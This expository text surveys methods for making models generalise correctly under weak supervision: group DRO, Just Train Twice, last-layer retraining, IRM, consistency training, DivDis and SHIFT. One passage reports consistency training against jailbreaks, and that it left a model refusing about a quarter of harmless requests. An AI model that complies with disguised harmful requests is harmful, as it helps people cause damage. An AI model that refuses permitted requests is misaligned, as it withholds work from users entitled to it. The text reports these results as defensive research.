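It can be safer to create a counterfactual example by changing the question rather than the answer. *RoboReward* (2026) starts with a video of a robot completing a task and writes a different instruction that the video does not fulfil. Anyone who sees the robot put a cup on a plate also knows that it did not put the cup in the sink. The new label is much easier to establish because the robot is known to have completed the original task, though a model still checks each new example.

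### From covered inputs to uncovered ones

Edits to covered inputs can teach a student about uncovered ones when the two differ only in how they combine familiar features. Suppose the weak supervisor labels only pictures in which bird and background match. An editor can cut a landbird out of a forest and paste it over a lake, and the edited picture keeps the original's label. In the terms of Lang and colleagues' theory, this gives the uncovered landbirds over water a covered neighbour of their own class.

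The same approach works for some film reviews. Replacing "incredible" with "wonderful" in a correctly labelled positive review produces a labelled example that the keyword rule would not have covered. But the inherited label can also be wrong. Changing "an incredible burden" to "an enormous burden" gives the student an incorrect positive pseudolabel in the uncovered set, where it would otherwise have had no label.

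Edits help less when the correct labels for uncovered inputs depend on something the supervisor can't recognize. A supervisor who knows that √4 is 2 can replace 3 with 4 in the proof for √3 and know to label the result as wrong. The two proofs then have the same wording but opposite labels, so the student can no longer accept a proof just because it looks like the textbook's. But the student could still learn to reject the proof only for perfect squares, and changing the number doesn't help the supervisor label the √8 proof correctly unless they can already see the false step.

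## Training for invariance

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited inputs to the training set. A developer can instead leave the inputs unchanged and change the training objective, so that the student's answer stops depending on an irrelevant feature. A model is *invariant* to a change in its input if the change doesn't affect its answer. The training data doesn't show which changes are irrelevant, so these methods all need extra information from the developer, though some need much more than others.

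### Minimizing the largest group loss

The most demanding method requires a group label for every training example, such as "landbird over water". It is *group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) study in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Group DRO averages the loss within each group and minimizes the largest of these averages:

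$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta)$$

where *θ* stands for the model's weights, *n*_g is the number of examples in group *g*, and ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i*. Ordinary training gives the smallest Waterbirds group, waterbirds over land, only about 1% of the total weight, but under group DRO that group determines the whole objective whenever its average loss is the largest.

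Like reweighting, the change can make little difference once a large network fits every training example almost perfectly, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues therefore prevented this close fit by strongly penalizing large weights or stopping training early. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent, with ordinary training before the arrow and group DRO after it.

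| Limit on fitting | Waterbirds | Celebrity photographs | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 → 76.9 | 41.1 → 41.1 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 → 84.6 | 37.8 → 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 → 86.0 | 25.0 → 88.3 | 66.0 → 77.7 |

A restricted network has to get some training examples wrong. Under ordinary training, these errors concentrate in the small groups, and on both image tasks this made worst-group accuracy even lower than before the restriction. Group DRO prevents that concentration. With early stopping, it lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

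Models also generalize less well on small groups. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues propose adding *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant that the developer tunes. The adjustment for the smallest Waterbirds group, which has 56 pictures, is about eight times as large as the adjustment for the largest, which has 3,498.

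### Using a model's errors to find exceptions

Recording the group of every example is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training two models. It trains the first briefly and collects the training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains the second on all the data, counting each of those examples several times. A briefly trained model has often learned the easy correlation and little else, so many of its errors should be exceptions to that correlation.

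On Waterbirds, this *error set* contained 87.5% of the waterbirds over land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. Just over half of the set (calculated from the paper's figures) were waterbirds over water, which follow the correlation. The first model probably got them wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class.

Yet removing these pictures lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every picture in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86.0%, so the mix of groups matters much more than the particular pictures.

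Just Train Twice still needs some group labels for tuning. The developer has to choose how long to train the first model and how many times to count each of its errors when training the second, and Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose both by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds, and from 81.1% to 40.6% on the celebrity photographs. But the validation set can be small. With 119 pictures, the method reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, though with half as many it reached only 76.0%.

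### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still be able to recognise the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of test pictures with plain grey. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a network trained on ordinary Waterbirds pictures, and from 38.4% to 94% for one trained only on pictures in which bird and background match.

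The second network is like a student whose weak supervisor skips every conflicting picture. It had learned to tell the birds apart, but in its last layer the background overrode the birds. Both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned the relevant features there. In tests without pretraining, the core feature was also usually recoverable, except in a data set that paired simple digits with CIFAR photographs, when the digits predicted the label perfectly.

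Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep the trained network but replace its last layer with a new one, trained on a small set in which all groups are equally common. The new layer reweights the existing features. The table shows their comparison of worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | Celebrity photographs | MNLI | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
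| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | Training and validation sets | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, for tuning and training | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

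Last-layer retraining used far fewer group labels than group DRO and roughly matched it on three of the four tasks. It has an advantage over Just Train Twice partly because it makes fuller use of the validation set, which Just Train Twice uses only for tuning.

Under weak supervision, last-layer retraining needs correct labels for a small number of inputs on which the core and spurious features conflict. This is realistic if the supervisor skipped those inputs out of caution and a more careful person could label some of them. If nobody can label them, the balanced set can't be built. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a later version by Qiu and colleagues that doesn't need a balanced set. It gives more weight to held-out examples with a high loss, so those examples still need correct labels.

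### When a high loss comes from wrong labels

Group DRO and Just Train Twice both treat a high loss as a sign that an example needs more weight in training. With pseudolabels, a high loss can also mean that the label is wrong, in which case the example should get less weight.

Suppose a weak supervisor labels 10,000 bird pictures, 500 of which are exceptions whose background conflicts with the bird. It mislabels 5% of the majority and 40% of the exceptions. A developer who compares pseudolabels with backgrounds will find 775 conflicts. Only 300 of these are correctly labelled exceptions. The other 475, or 61%, are mislabelled majority pictures. The 200 mislabelled exceptions have pseudolabels that match their backgrounds, so they look like ordinary examples.

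The next table shows the error rates, in percent, that three students would have against these pseudolabels. The last column is calculated after subtracting each group's share of wrong labels, which is 61% for the conflicting group and 2% for the matching group.

| Student | Label conflicts with background | Label matches background | Largest error | Largest error after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
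| Always identifies the bird correctly | 61 | 2 | 61 | 0 |
| Sorts by background | 100 | 0 | 100 | 39 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |

Random guessing has a lower largest group error than a perfect student. Just Train Twice has a similar problem. If its first model classifies by background, the error set is exactly these 775 pictures. Counting each one 20 times gives the wrongly labelled majority pictures a total weight of 9,500, compared with 9,025 for the correctly labelled ones.

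Subtracting the right baseline from each group's loss ranks the perfect student first. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe such baselines in *Invariant Risk Minimization* as a way to stop noisy data sources from dominating the objective. But the right baseline here is the supervisor's error rate in each group, which a developer can estimate only with true labels.

Checking a small sample could be enough to choose the right response. In a random sample of 50 of the 775 pictures, about 31 would have wrong labels. The developer should then correct or discard the mislabeled examples, much as confidence-based retraining discards inputs on which the student has low confidence. If nearly all 50 labels were right, the group would need more weight instead.

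### Correlations that vary between environments

*Invariant risk minimization*, or IRM, doesn't need group labels. It needs data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals or countries, and a record of which example came from which. It assumes that the spurious correlation varies between environments while the core feature predicts the label equally well in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation on which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. Their practical version trains a predictor Φ to minimize

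$$\sum_{e}\Bigl[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

where *R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e* and *w* is a multiplier fixed at 1. The second term is a penalty. It is zero if no environment's loss would start to fall when all the predictions became slightly larger or slightly smaller.

Their main test uses coloured MNIST digits. The label depends on whether the digit is 0–4 or 5–9, but the researchers flip 25% of the labels at random. They colour each digit red or green so that the colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in testing. A rule based on colour is therefore right on 85% of training examples, if the environments are equally large, and 10% of test examples. A rule based on shape is right on 75% of both.

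Giving more weight to one of the two environments can't remove this shortcut, because colour agrees with the label in at least 80% of cases in any mixture of them. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, minimizing the largest loss across environments amounts to minimizing some weighted average of their losses. IRM instead uses the difference between the two environments' rates of agreement, 80% and 90%.

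For example, suppose the label, colour and shape are each −1 or +1 and the loss is squared error. The average product of colour and label is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so the best colour-based prediction for both together is 0.7 times the colour. That multiplier is slightly too high for the first environment and slightly too low for the second, so the derivatives with respect to *w* are +0.14 and −0.14. For shape, the best multiplier is 0.5 in both environments, so both derivatives are zero.

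| Prediction | Summed loss | Summed penalty | Total with *λ* = 1 | Total with *λ* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 1.02 | 0.039 | 1.06 | 4.94 |
| 0.5 × shape | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

A large *λ* therefore favours shape, even though colour fits the training data better. In the real experiment, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only greyscale digits scored about 73% on both.

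This success seems fragile. According to *Fishr* (2021), the network's settings came from a random search over 50 trials, which chose a *λ* of about 91,257. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on its own coloured digits, divided into environments in two ways, and found it no better than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of colour and shape, so that colour was the feature to keep. The problem is the same in the abstract, but the practical version of IRM failed more clearly. All these tests use simple digits, so they don't establish how IRM performs on realistic data.

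For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across new ones, if training includes at least *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* sufficiently varied environments. Here *d* is the number of input dimensions and *r* is the number that the representation keeps. Keeping 10 of 100 dimensions, for example, requires 100 environments. They have no such guarantee for nonlinear networks, although two environments were enough for the coloured digits.

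IRM assumes that the features it should learn have the same relationship to the label in every environment, and a weak supervisor can break this assumption. The coloured digits satisfy it because the same share of labels is flipped in every environment. If a supervisor mislabelled 10% of one environment and 30% of the other, shape would predict the pseudolabel with 90% accuracy in one and 70% in the other, so IRM would penalize shape as if it were spurious.

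A supervisor that sorts birds by background would be even worse. Suppose bird and background match in 95% of the pictures from one country and 80% of those from another. The background then predicts the pseudolabel perfectly in both countries, while the bird's predictive value varies, so IRM would keep the background and discard the bird. If the supervisor instead labels only matching pictures, both features predict the label perfectly everywhere and the penalty doesn't favor either one.

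### The same answer with and without a cue

Sometimes a developer knows exactly which change should make no difference to the model's response and can add it to any input. *Consistency training* then trains the model to respond the same way with and without the change. It needs no true labels, so the developer can apply it to uncovered inputs as well as covered ones.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) use a user's opinion as the cue in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They first ask a model a plain question *x* and record its reasoning and answer, *y*. They then add a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, which gives a new prompt *x*′, and train the model to produce the original response by minimizing

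$$L_{\text{output}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x')$$

They choose the suggested answer at random, so it is sometimes right. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this one cue and tested it on new tasks with the same cue and eight others. For every cue except the last, the table shows how many percentage points more often the model gave a biased answer with the cue than without it. For the last cue, it shows how often the model's choice changed when the two options swapped places. The control model was trained on its own answers to plain questions.

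| Cue | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the cue in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Black square marks the right answer in the examples and a wrong one in the question | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight new cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

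Training on one cue gave partial protection against some very different ones, with a 37% reduction on average. It did almost nothing to reduce the influence of option order, perhaps because that cue adds no text for the model to ignore. A developer couldn't train on option order in the same way either, because every version of the question lists its options in some order. The training also did not make answers more consistent when Chua and colleagues paraphrased the questions.

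One result is especially relevant to supervisors who can't check a model's work. Biased reasoning is hard to spot when it is internally consistent and supports the final answer. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the share of responses with such reasoning fell from 27.2% in the original model to 15.1% after consistency training, although nobody had judged whether the reasoning used in training was correct.

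Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to newer models and to *jailbreaks*, which disguise a harmful request so that a model won't refuse it. They also tried training the model's internal activations to match, with the loss

$$L_{\text{activation}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t,l}\ \bigl\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x') - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\bigr\|^2$$

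Here *h* is the activation at layer *l* and position *t*, and *θ*₀ are the weights before training. The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share.

With either method, four Gemma models resisted a user's wrong suggestion about 10 to 15 percentage points more often. The next table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent.

| Behaviour | Before training | Output training | Activation training |
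|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Answers a harmless request that looks harmful | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

Output training nearly eliminated compliance on this jailbreak test, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. The jailbreak data contained only requests the model should refuse, so the model could fit this data partly by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues expect mixing in suitable harmless requests to fix this. The test included jailbreaks that were not in the training data, but the reported results don't separate them from those that were.

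Consistency training spreads the model's existing behaviour, whether good or bad. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the harmful requests that the model refused when they were undisguised. Under weak supervision, someone must be able to judge the model's answer to the undisguised request, or at least have good reason to trust it. Otherwise the training can make a wrong answer more stable.

### Invariance to changes that matter

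A model can also learn to ignore too much. After Chua and colleagues trained their model to disregard users' suggestions, its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes. The correct answers to the training questions did not depend on what the user had written, but the correct responses in these tasks did.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study this kind of error in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The usual *adversarial example* is an input with a small change that alters the model's answer but not the true label. Developers often defend against such examples by training a model to keep its answer under every change smaller than some limit *ε*. Tramèr and colleagues looked for *invariance-based* adversarial examples, in which a change within the limit alters the true label but not the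 model's answer. In one, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the test digits, to give the original label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered digits within that limit and asked people to label the results. Their automated method slightly shifted and rotated training pictures of other digits, chose the one most similar to the original, and changed the original to look more like it. They also made some examples by hand.

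| Altered digits | People gave a new label | Model agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 37% | 60% |
| Made by hand | 88% | 12% |

A model that classified every original digit correctly and never changed its answer would agree with people 63% and 12% of the time. The guaranteed invariance therefore accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. The guarantee was sound, but it assumed that the true label never changes within the limit.

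Lowering the limit *ε* below the smallest change that alters the true label doesn't fully solve the problem, because harmless changes larger than *ε* may still alter the model's answer. If *ε* is above that size, the model has to give inputs from two classes the same label. Tramèr and colleagues show that a better measure of distance could avoid this trade-off, but only if it always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. Finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify each new input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

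Likewise, someone who could specify a similarity structure for coverage expansion that follows the true classes everywhere would no longer need the student to work out the labels. In practice, a weak supervisor can list only some changes that seem irrelevant, and may judge them by the inputs it understands. For example, renaming the variables in a simple program doesn't affect what the program does, but some complex programs look up variables by name, and renaming can break them. A supervisor that has checked only simple programs might train the student to ignore the names, and no test on simple programs would expose the mistake.

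## Detecting rival generalizations and choosing between them

Invariance training works only if the developer knows which change the student should ignore. Often nobody knows this, and the uncovered inputs have no labels to check the student against. But the developer can still compare students. If two students fit the pseudolabels equally well but label an uncovered input differently, at least one is wrong about that input.

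### Disagreement between training runs

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which a spurious feature improves accuracy on the training distribution, so identically trained models should share the fault. When a procedure is underspecified, how the model generalizes can depend on accidents such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

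They trained 50 copies of a standard image network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also finetuned BiT, a larger pretrained network, 30 times. The table shows mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
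| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The runs differed at least ten times as much on some kinds of altered pictures as on ordinary ones. A run's accuracy on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on altered ones.

McCoy, Min and Linzen found an even wider spread in language in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They finetuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on the HANS sentences that swap subject and object. The earlier HANS study had reported 0% for BERT on such sentences, which is the bottom of this range.

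These runs reached different solutions, rather than better and worse versions of one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the runs that handled word overlap well and those that handled it badly lie in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings with low training loss.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

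Without any labels, a developer can measure how often two models disagree on uncovered inputs, and this rate puts a lower limit on their average error. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of inputs on which they disagree. If they disagree on 20% of the uncovered inputs, their average error rate there is at least 10%.

Disagreement between models sets a lower limit on their average error, but no upper limit. On ObjectNet, pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on 50.9% of the pictures, which implies an average error of at least 25%. The actual error was 74%, because both models in a pair were often wrong about the same picture.

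The HANS results include a more extreme case. The next table shows percentage accuracy over the 100 runs for three kinds of sentence on which the overlap rule fails.

| First sentence, and the sentence it does not imply | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors"; "The doctors saw the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| "The senators mentioned the artist"; "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0 | 66 | 19 |
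| "The senators were helped by the managers"; "The senators helped the managers" | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Disagreement between runs would alert a developer to the problem with the first two kinds. On the passive sentences, every run was wrong at least 96% of the time, so no two runs could disagree on more than 8% of them. A developer who took agreement as a sign of safety would therefore trust the models most on the passive sentences, even though the models did worst on them.

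All 100 runs used the same pretrained weights, architecture and training set, so they could easily share a bias. Repeating the pretraining can expose more variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and finetuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The models did about equally well on the standard test but differed widely in how closely they followed gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between their gender associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and part of that range came from the pretraining.

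However, changing the seed doesn't remove a preference that standard training creates. In experiments by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, networks of several types all relied on the simplest feature. If the type of bird matches the background in every covered picture, a hundred students trained from different seeds may all sort the pictures by background.

### Training students to disagree

Instead of hoping that different seeds lead to different rules, a developer can train for the difference. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with a method called DivDis. It trains one network with several *heads*, which are separate final layers that each give their own answer. Every head has to fit the labels, but training also pushes the heads' answers on unlabelled inputs to be statistically independent. It minimizes

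$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i;f_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr)$$

- ***L*(*f*ᵢ)** is the ordinary loss of head *i* on the labelled inputs.
- ***I*(*f*ᵢ; *f*ⱼ)** is the *mutual information* between two heads on the unlabelled inputs, meaning how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.
- **The last term** keeps the share of inputs that a head puts in each class close to an expected share *p*(*y*). Without it, a head could differ from the others by giving every unlabelled input the same label.

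Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations of bird and background in equal numbers. A head that sorts by bird and one that sorts by background agree on half of the pictures, and knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. Two heads that both sort by background have a mutual information of 1 bit. So do two heads that always give opposite answers, because they still use the same feature. This is why Lee and colleagues aim for independence rather than maximum disagreement.

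To choose a head in DivDis, the developer then ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads disagree, obtains true labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. With two heads and two classes, the label on any disputed input favours one head over the other.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background match in every labelled picture. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to choose the better of two independently trained networks gave only 36.0%, so the labels helped little without a candidate that classified by the bird. DivDis with four labels also did better than last-layer retraining with 128.

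This setup resembles weak supervision, since the uncovered inputs can serve as the unlabelled set. But that set must include enough inputs on which the rival features conflict. If bird and background conflict in only 5% of the unlabelled pictures, the bird head and the background head have a mutual information of 0.71 bits. The objective then favours any other pair of heads that fits the labels and is closer to independent.

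This may help explain a weaker result on the usual celebrity photographs, where DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group with or without group labels for tuning. Just Train Twice did much better than DivDis with those labels and worse without them.

*Agree to Disagree* (2022), which appeared at about the same time, uses the same basic idea. It trains its models one after another, with a penalty for agreeing on unlabelled data, and also reports success when the spurious feature predicts every training label. A later analysis, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), defines a data set's *spurious ratio* as the share of inputs on which the spurious rule gives the true label. The ratio is 0.5 in the balanced example above and 0.95 in the lopsided one.

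### Who can label the disputed inputs

DivDis needs true labels for exactly the inputs on which the rival rules conflict, and a weak supervisor may have skipped those because they were too hard. Unreliable labels can lead to a worse choice of head. Suppose that on the disputed inputs two heads always disagree, one of them is always right, and the supervisor's mistakes are independent. The table gives the chance that the head matching most of the supervisor's labels is the right one.

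| Supervisor's accuracy on disputed inputs | 15 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 21% | 2% |

More labels help only if the supervisor is right more than half the time on the inputs where the rival generalizations disagree, however accurate it is elsewhere. A supervisor that sorts birds by background would choose the background head every time. For the same reason, people using their own labels to choose would select the human simulator over the direct translator that Christiano and colleagues hope for.

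The method is more promising when the supervisor skipped the inputs out of caution or to save time. A dispute between the students then shows where extra effort is worthwhile, and it may turn a hard question into an easier one. A supervisor who can't judge the textbook proof for √8 might learn that one student accepts the step from "8 divides *p*²" to "8 divides *p*" and the other rejects it. The supervisor can then show that the step is false by trying a few values of *p*.

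Lee and colleagues also describe a way to choose without labelling any disputed input. They trained two heads on the combined pictures of digits and vehicles that Shah, Tamuly and colleagues had used, then made heat maps showing that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A person who knows that the task concerns vehicles can pick the right head from a single training picture. This works because the rival features occupy different parts of the picture. A heat map would not separate a bird's shape from its colour, because both occupy the same part.

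### Removing features by inspection

Inspecting the features inside a model extends this approach to text and to features that share the same part of an input. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduce SHIFT, a method in which a person removes irrelevant features from a trained classifier. They tested it on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

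The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Sparse autoencoders, the tool that Wang and colleagues used to find the "toxic persona" feature, split these activations into features that a person can try to interpret. Marks and colleagues then estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answers. If a feature has activation *a* and the classifier's loss is *m*, setting the feature to zero changes the loss by roughly

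$$-a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This estimate takes much less computation than removing every feature in turn. To make it more accurate, the researchers took the derivative at ten points between *a* and zero. They found 67 important features and looked at the texts that activated each one most strongly. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to a person's profession, including features that promote words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. They could then retrain the classifier on the original biographies.

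The next table shows the results on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column gives the percentage of answers that match the person's gender, which would be 50% for a perfect classifier.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
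| Removal of 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT performed almost as well as training on balanced labels, without using any biography of a male nurse or a female professor. Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as a method that used labels for both profession and gender.

The person needed to know only that gender is irrelevant to profession, which is far easier than knowing anyone's profession. The judgement may be harder in other tasks. For example, a student that rejects the textbook proof only for perfect squares might have a "perfect square" feature. A supervisor who knows that √4 is 2 would probably consider that feature relevant and keep it.

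Developers can also have a model make the judgement. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns SHIFT into an automated test with a language model as the judge, and reports that removing features improved biased classifiers built on both Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. But if people can't check the judge's decisions, the judge is another weak supervisor.

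### Missed and mixed features

Inspection can find only features that the autoencoder represents. In the models that Marks and colleagues studied, the autoencoders left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a spurious feature could be in that remainder. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used specialised autoencoders that capture rarer features, and worst-group accuracy on the same biographies rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. This suggests that the general autoencoders missed something useful. But the paper used balanced labels to choose which features to remove, and SHIFT is meant for people who don't have such labels.

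Removing only part of a spurious signal may not correct any mistakes. Suppose the profession contributes 2 to a classifier's score, and four gender features contribute 1 each. For a male nurse, the gender features favor the wrong answer and outweigh the profession by 4 to 2. Removing one leaves 3 against 2, so the answer doesn't change, while removing three leaves 1 against 2 and corrects it. A developer who tested the gender features one at a time would see no changed answers and might conclude that none of them mattered.

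Real networks can spread their evidence this way. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features of an image classifier one at a time, and the predicted class never changed.

An autoencoder feature can also mix information the task needs with information it doesn't. If one feature responds both to "she" and to descriptions of hospital work, removing it discards evidence about nursing, but keeping it preserves the gender bias. Marks and colleagues note that removal can disrupt the intended signal, and they retrain to restore it. Retraining raised accuracy by 4.6 points in their experiment.

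Blocking a feature during training, unlike removing it afterwards, lets the model learn to rely more on other features. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025) does this with unwanted concepts. Consider the earlier example of gradient descent with one large and one small feature. If both always predict the label, removing the large feature after training leaves only the small one's contribution of 0.10 to the output, which a little noise could reverse. If training can't use the large feature at all, the small one's contribution grows to the full 1.00.

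Blocking one shortcut can strengthen another that nobody noticed. Suppose three features, of sizes 3, 2 and 1, always predict the label, and only the smallest is the core feature. The table shows how much each contributes after training.

| Feature | Nothing blocked | Largest feature blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut, size 3 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Unnoticed shortcut, size 2 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Core feature, size 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

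The core feature gains weight, but the unnoticed shortcut gains more, and the student still follows the shortcut whenever the two conflict.

Blocking can also remove something the task needs. In Nadaf's experiment on emergent misalignment, blocking stopped the model from learning either the narrow behaviour or the broad one, which would have been a failure if the narrow behaviour had been useful.

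### Human judgements of similarity

Removing features changes the similarity structure indirectly. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) instead train the structure directly on people's judgements of which pictures are alike. *Nature* published the work in November 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

They found that image networks usually represent close relationships well, such as those between dog breeds, but not broader ones. One network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similarities in texture, colour or background. If a weak supervisor labelled a few plants, a student with this representation might extend the label to lizards.

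The human data come from an *odd-one-out* task. People see three pictures and choose the one that fits least, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had already shown that a linear adjustment fitted to such choices made a network's similarities more human-like on new pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues build on this in three steps:

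1. **Fit a surrogate for human judgement.** They take a strong pretrained network and adjust its representation *x* to *Wx* + *b*, so that its similarities match people's choices and their uncertainty. A penalty keeps *W* from distorting the close relationships that the network already represents well.
2. **Label new pictures.** They sort ImageNet pictures into clusters using the adjusted representation. Each new set of three has two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and the surrogate gives each pair a probability of being the most similar.
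3. **Train other networks.** They finetune each student network to give the same probabilities as the surrogate, with a penalty for moving too far from its original weights.

For pictures *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that *i* and *j* are the most similar pair is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}+e^{S_{ik}/\tau}+e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

where *S* is the similarity of two representations and *τ* controls how sharply the probabilities differ. Suppose *τ* is 1 and the surrogate gives a lizard and a dog a similarity of 2, the lizard and a fern 1, and the dog and the fern 0. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. A student that reverses the first two similarities gives the lizard and the fern 67%. Training reduces this mismatch by moving the lizard closer to the dog and away from the fern.

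Muttenthaler and colleagues then collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original networks matched the majority choice 36–57% of the time and the finetuned ones 66–69%. Individual people matched the majority of the others only 62% of the time.

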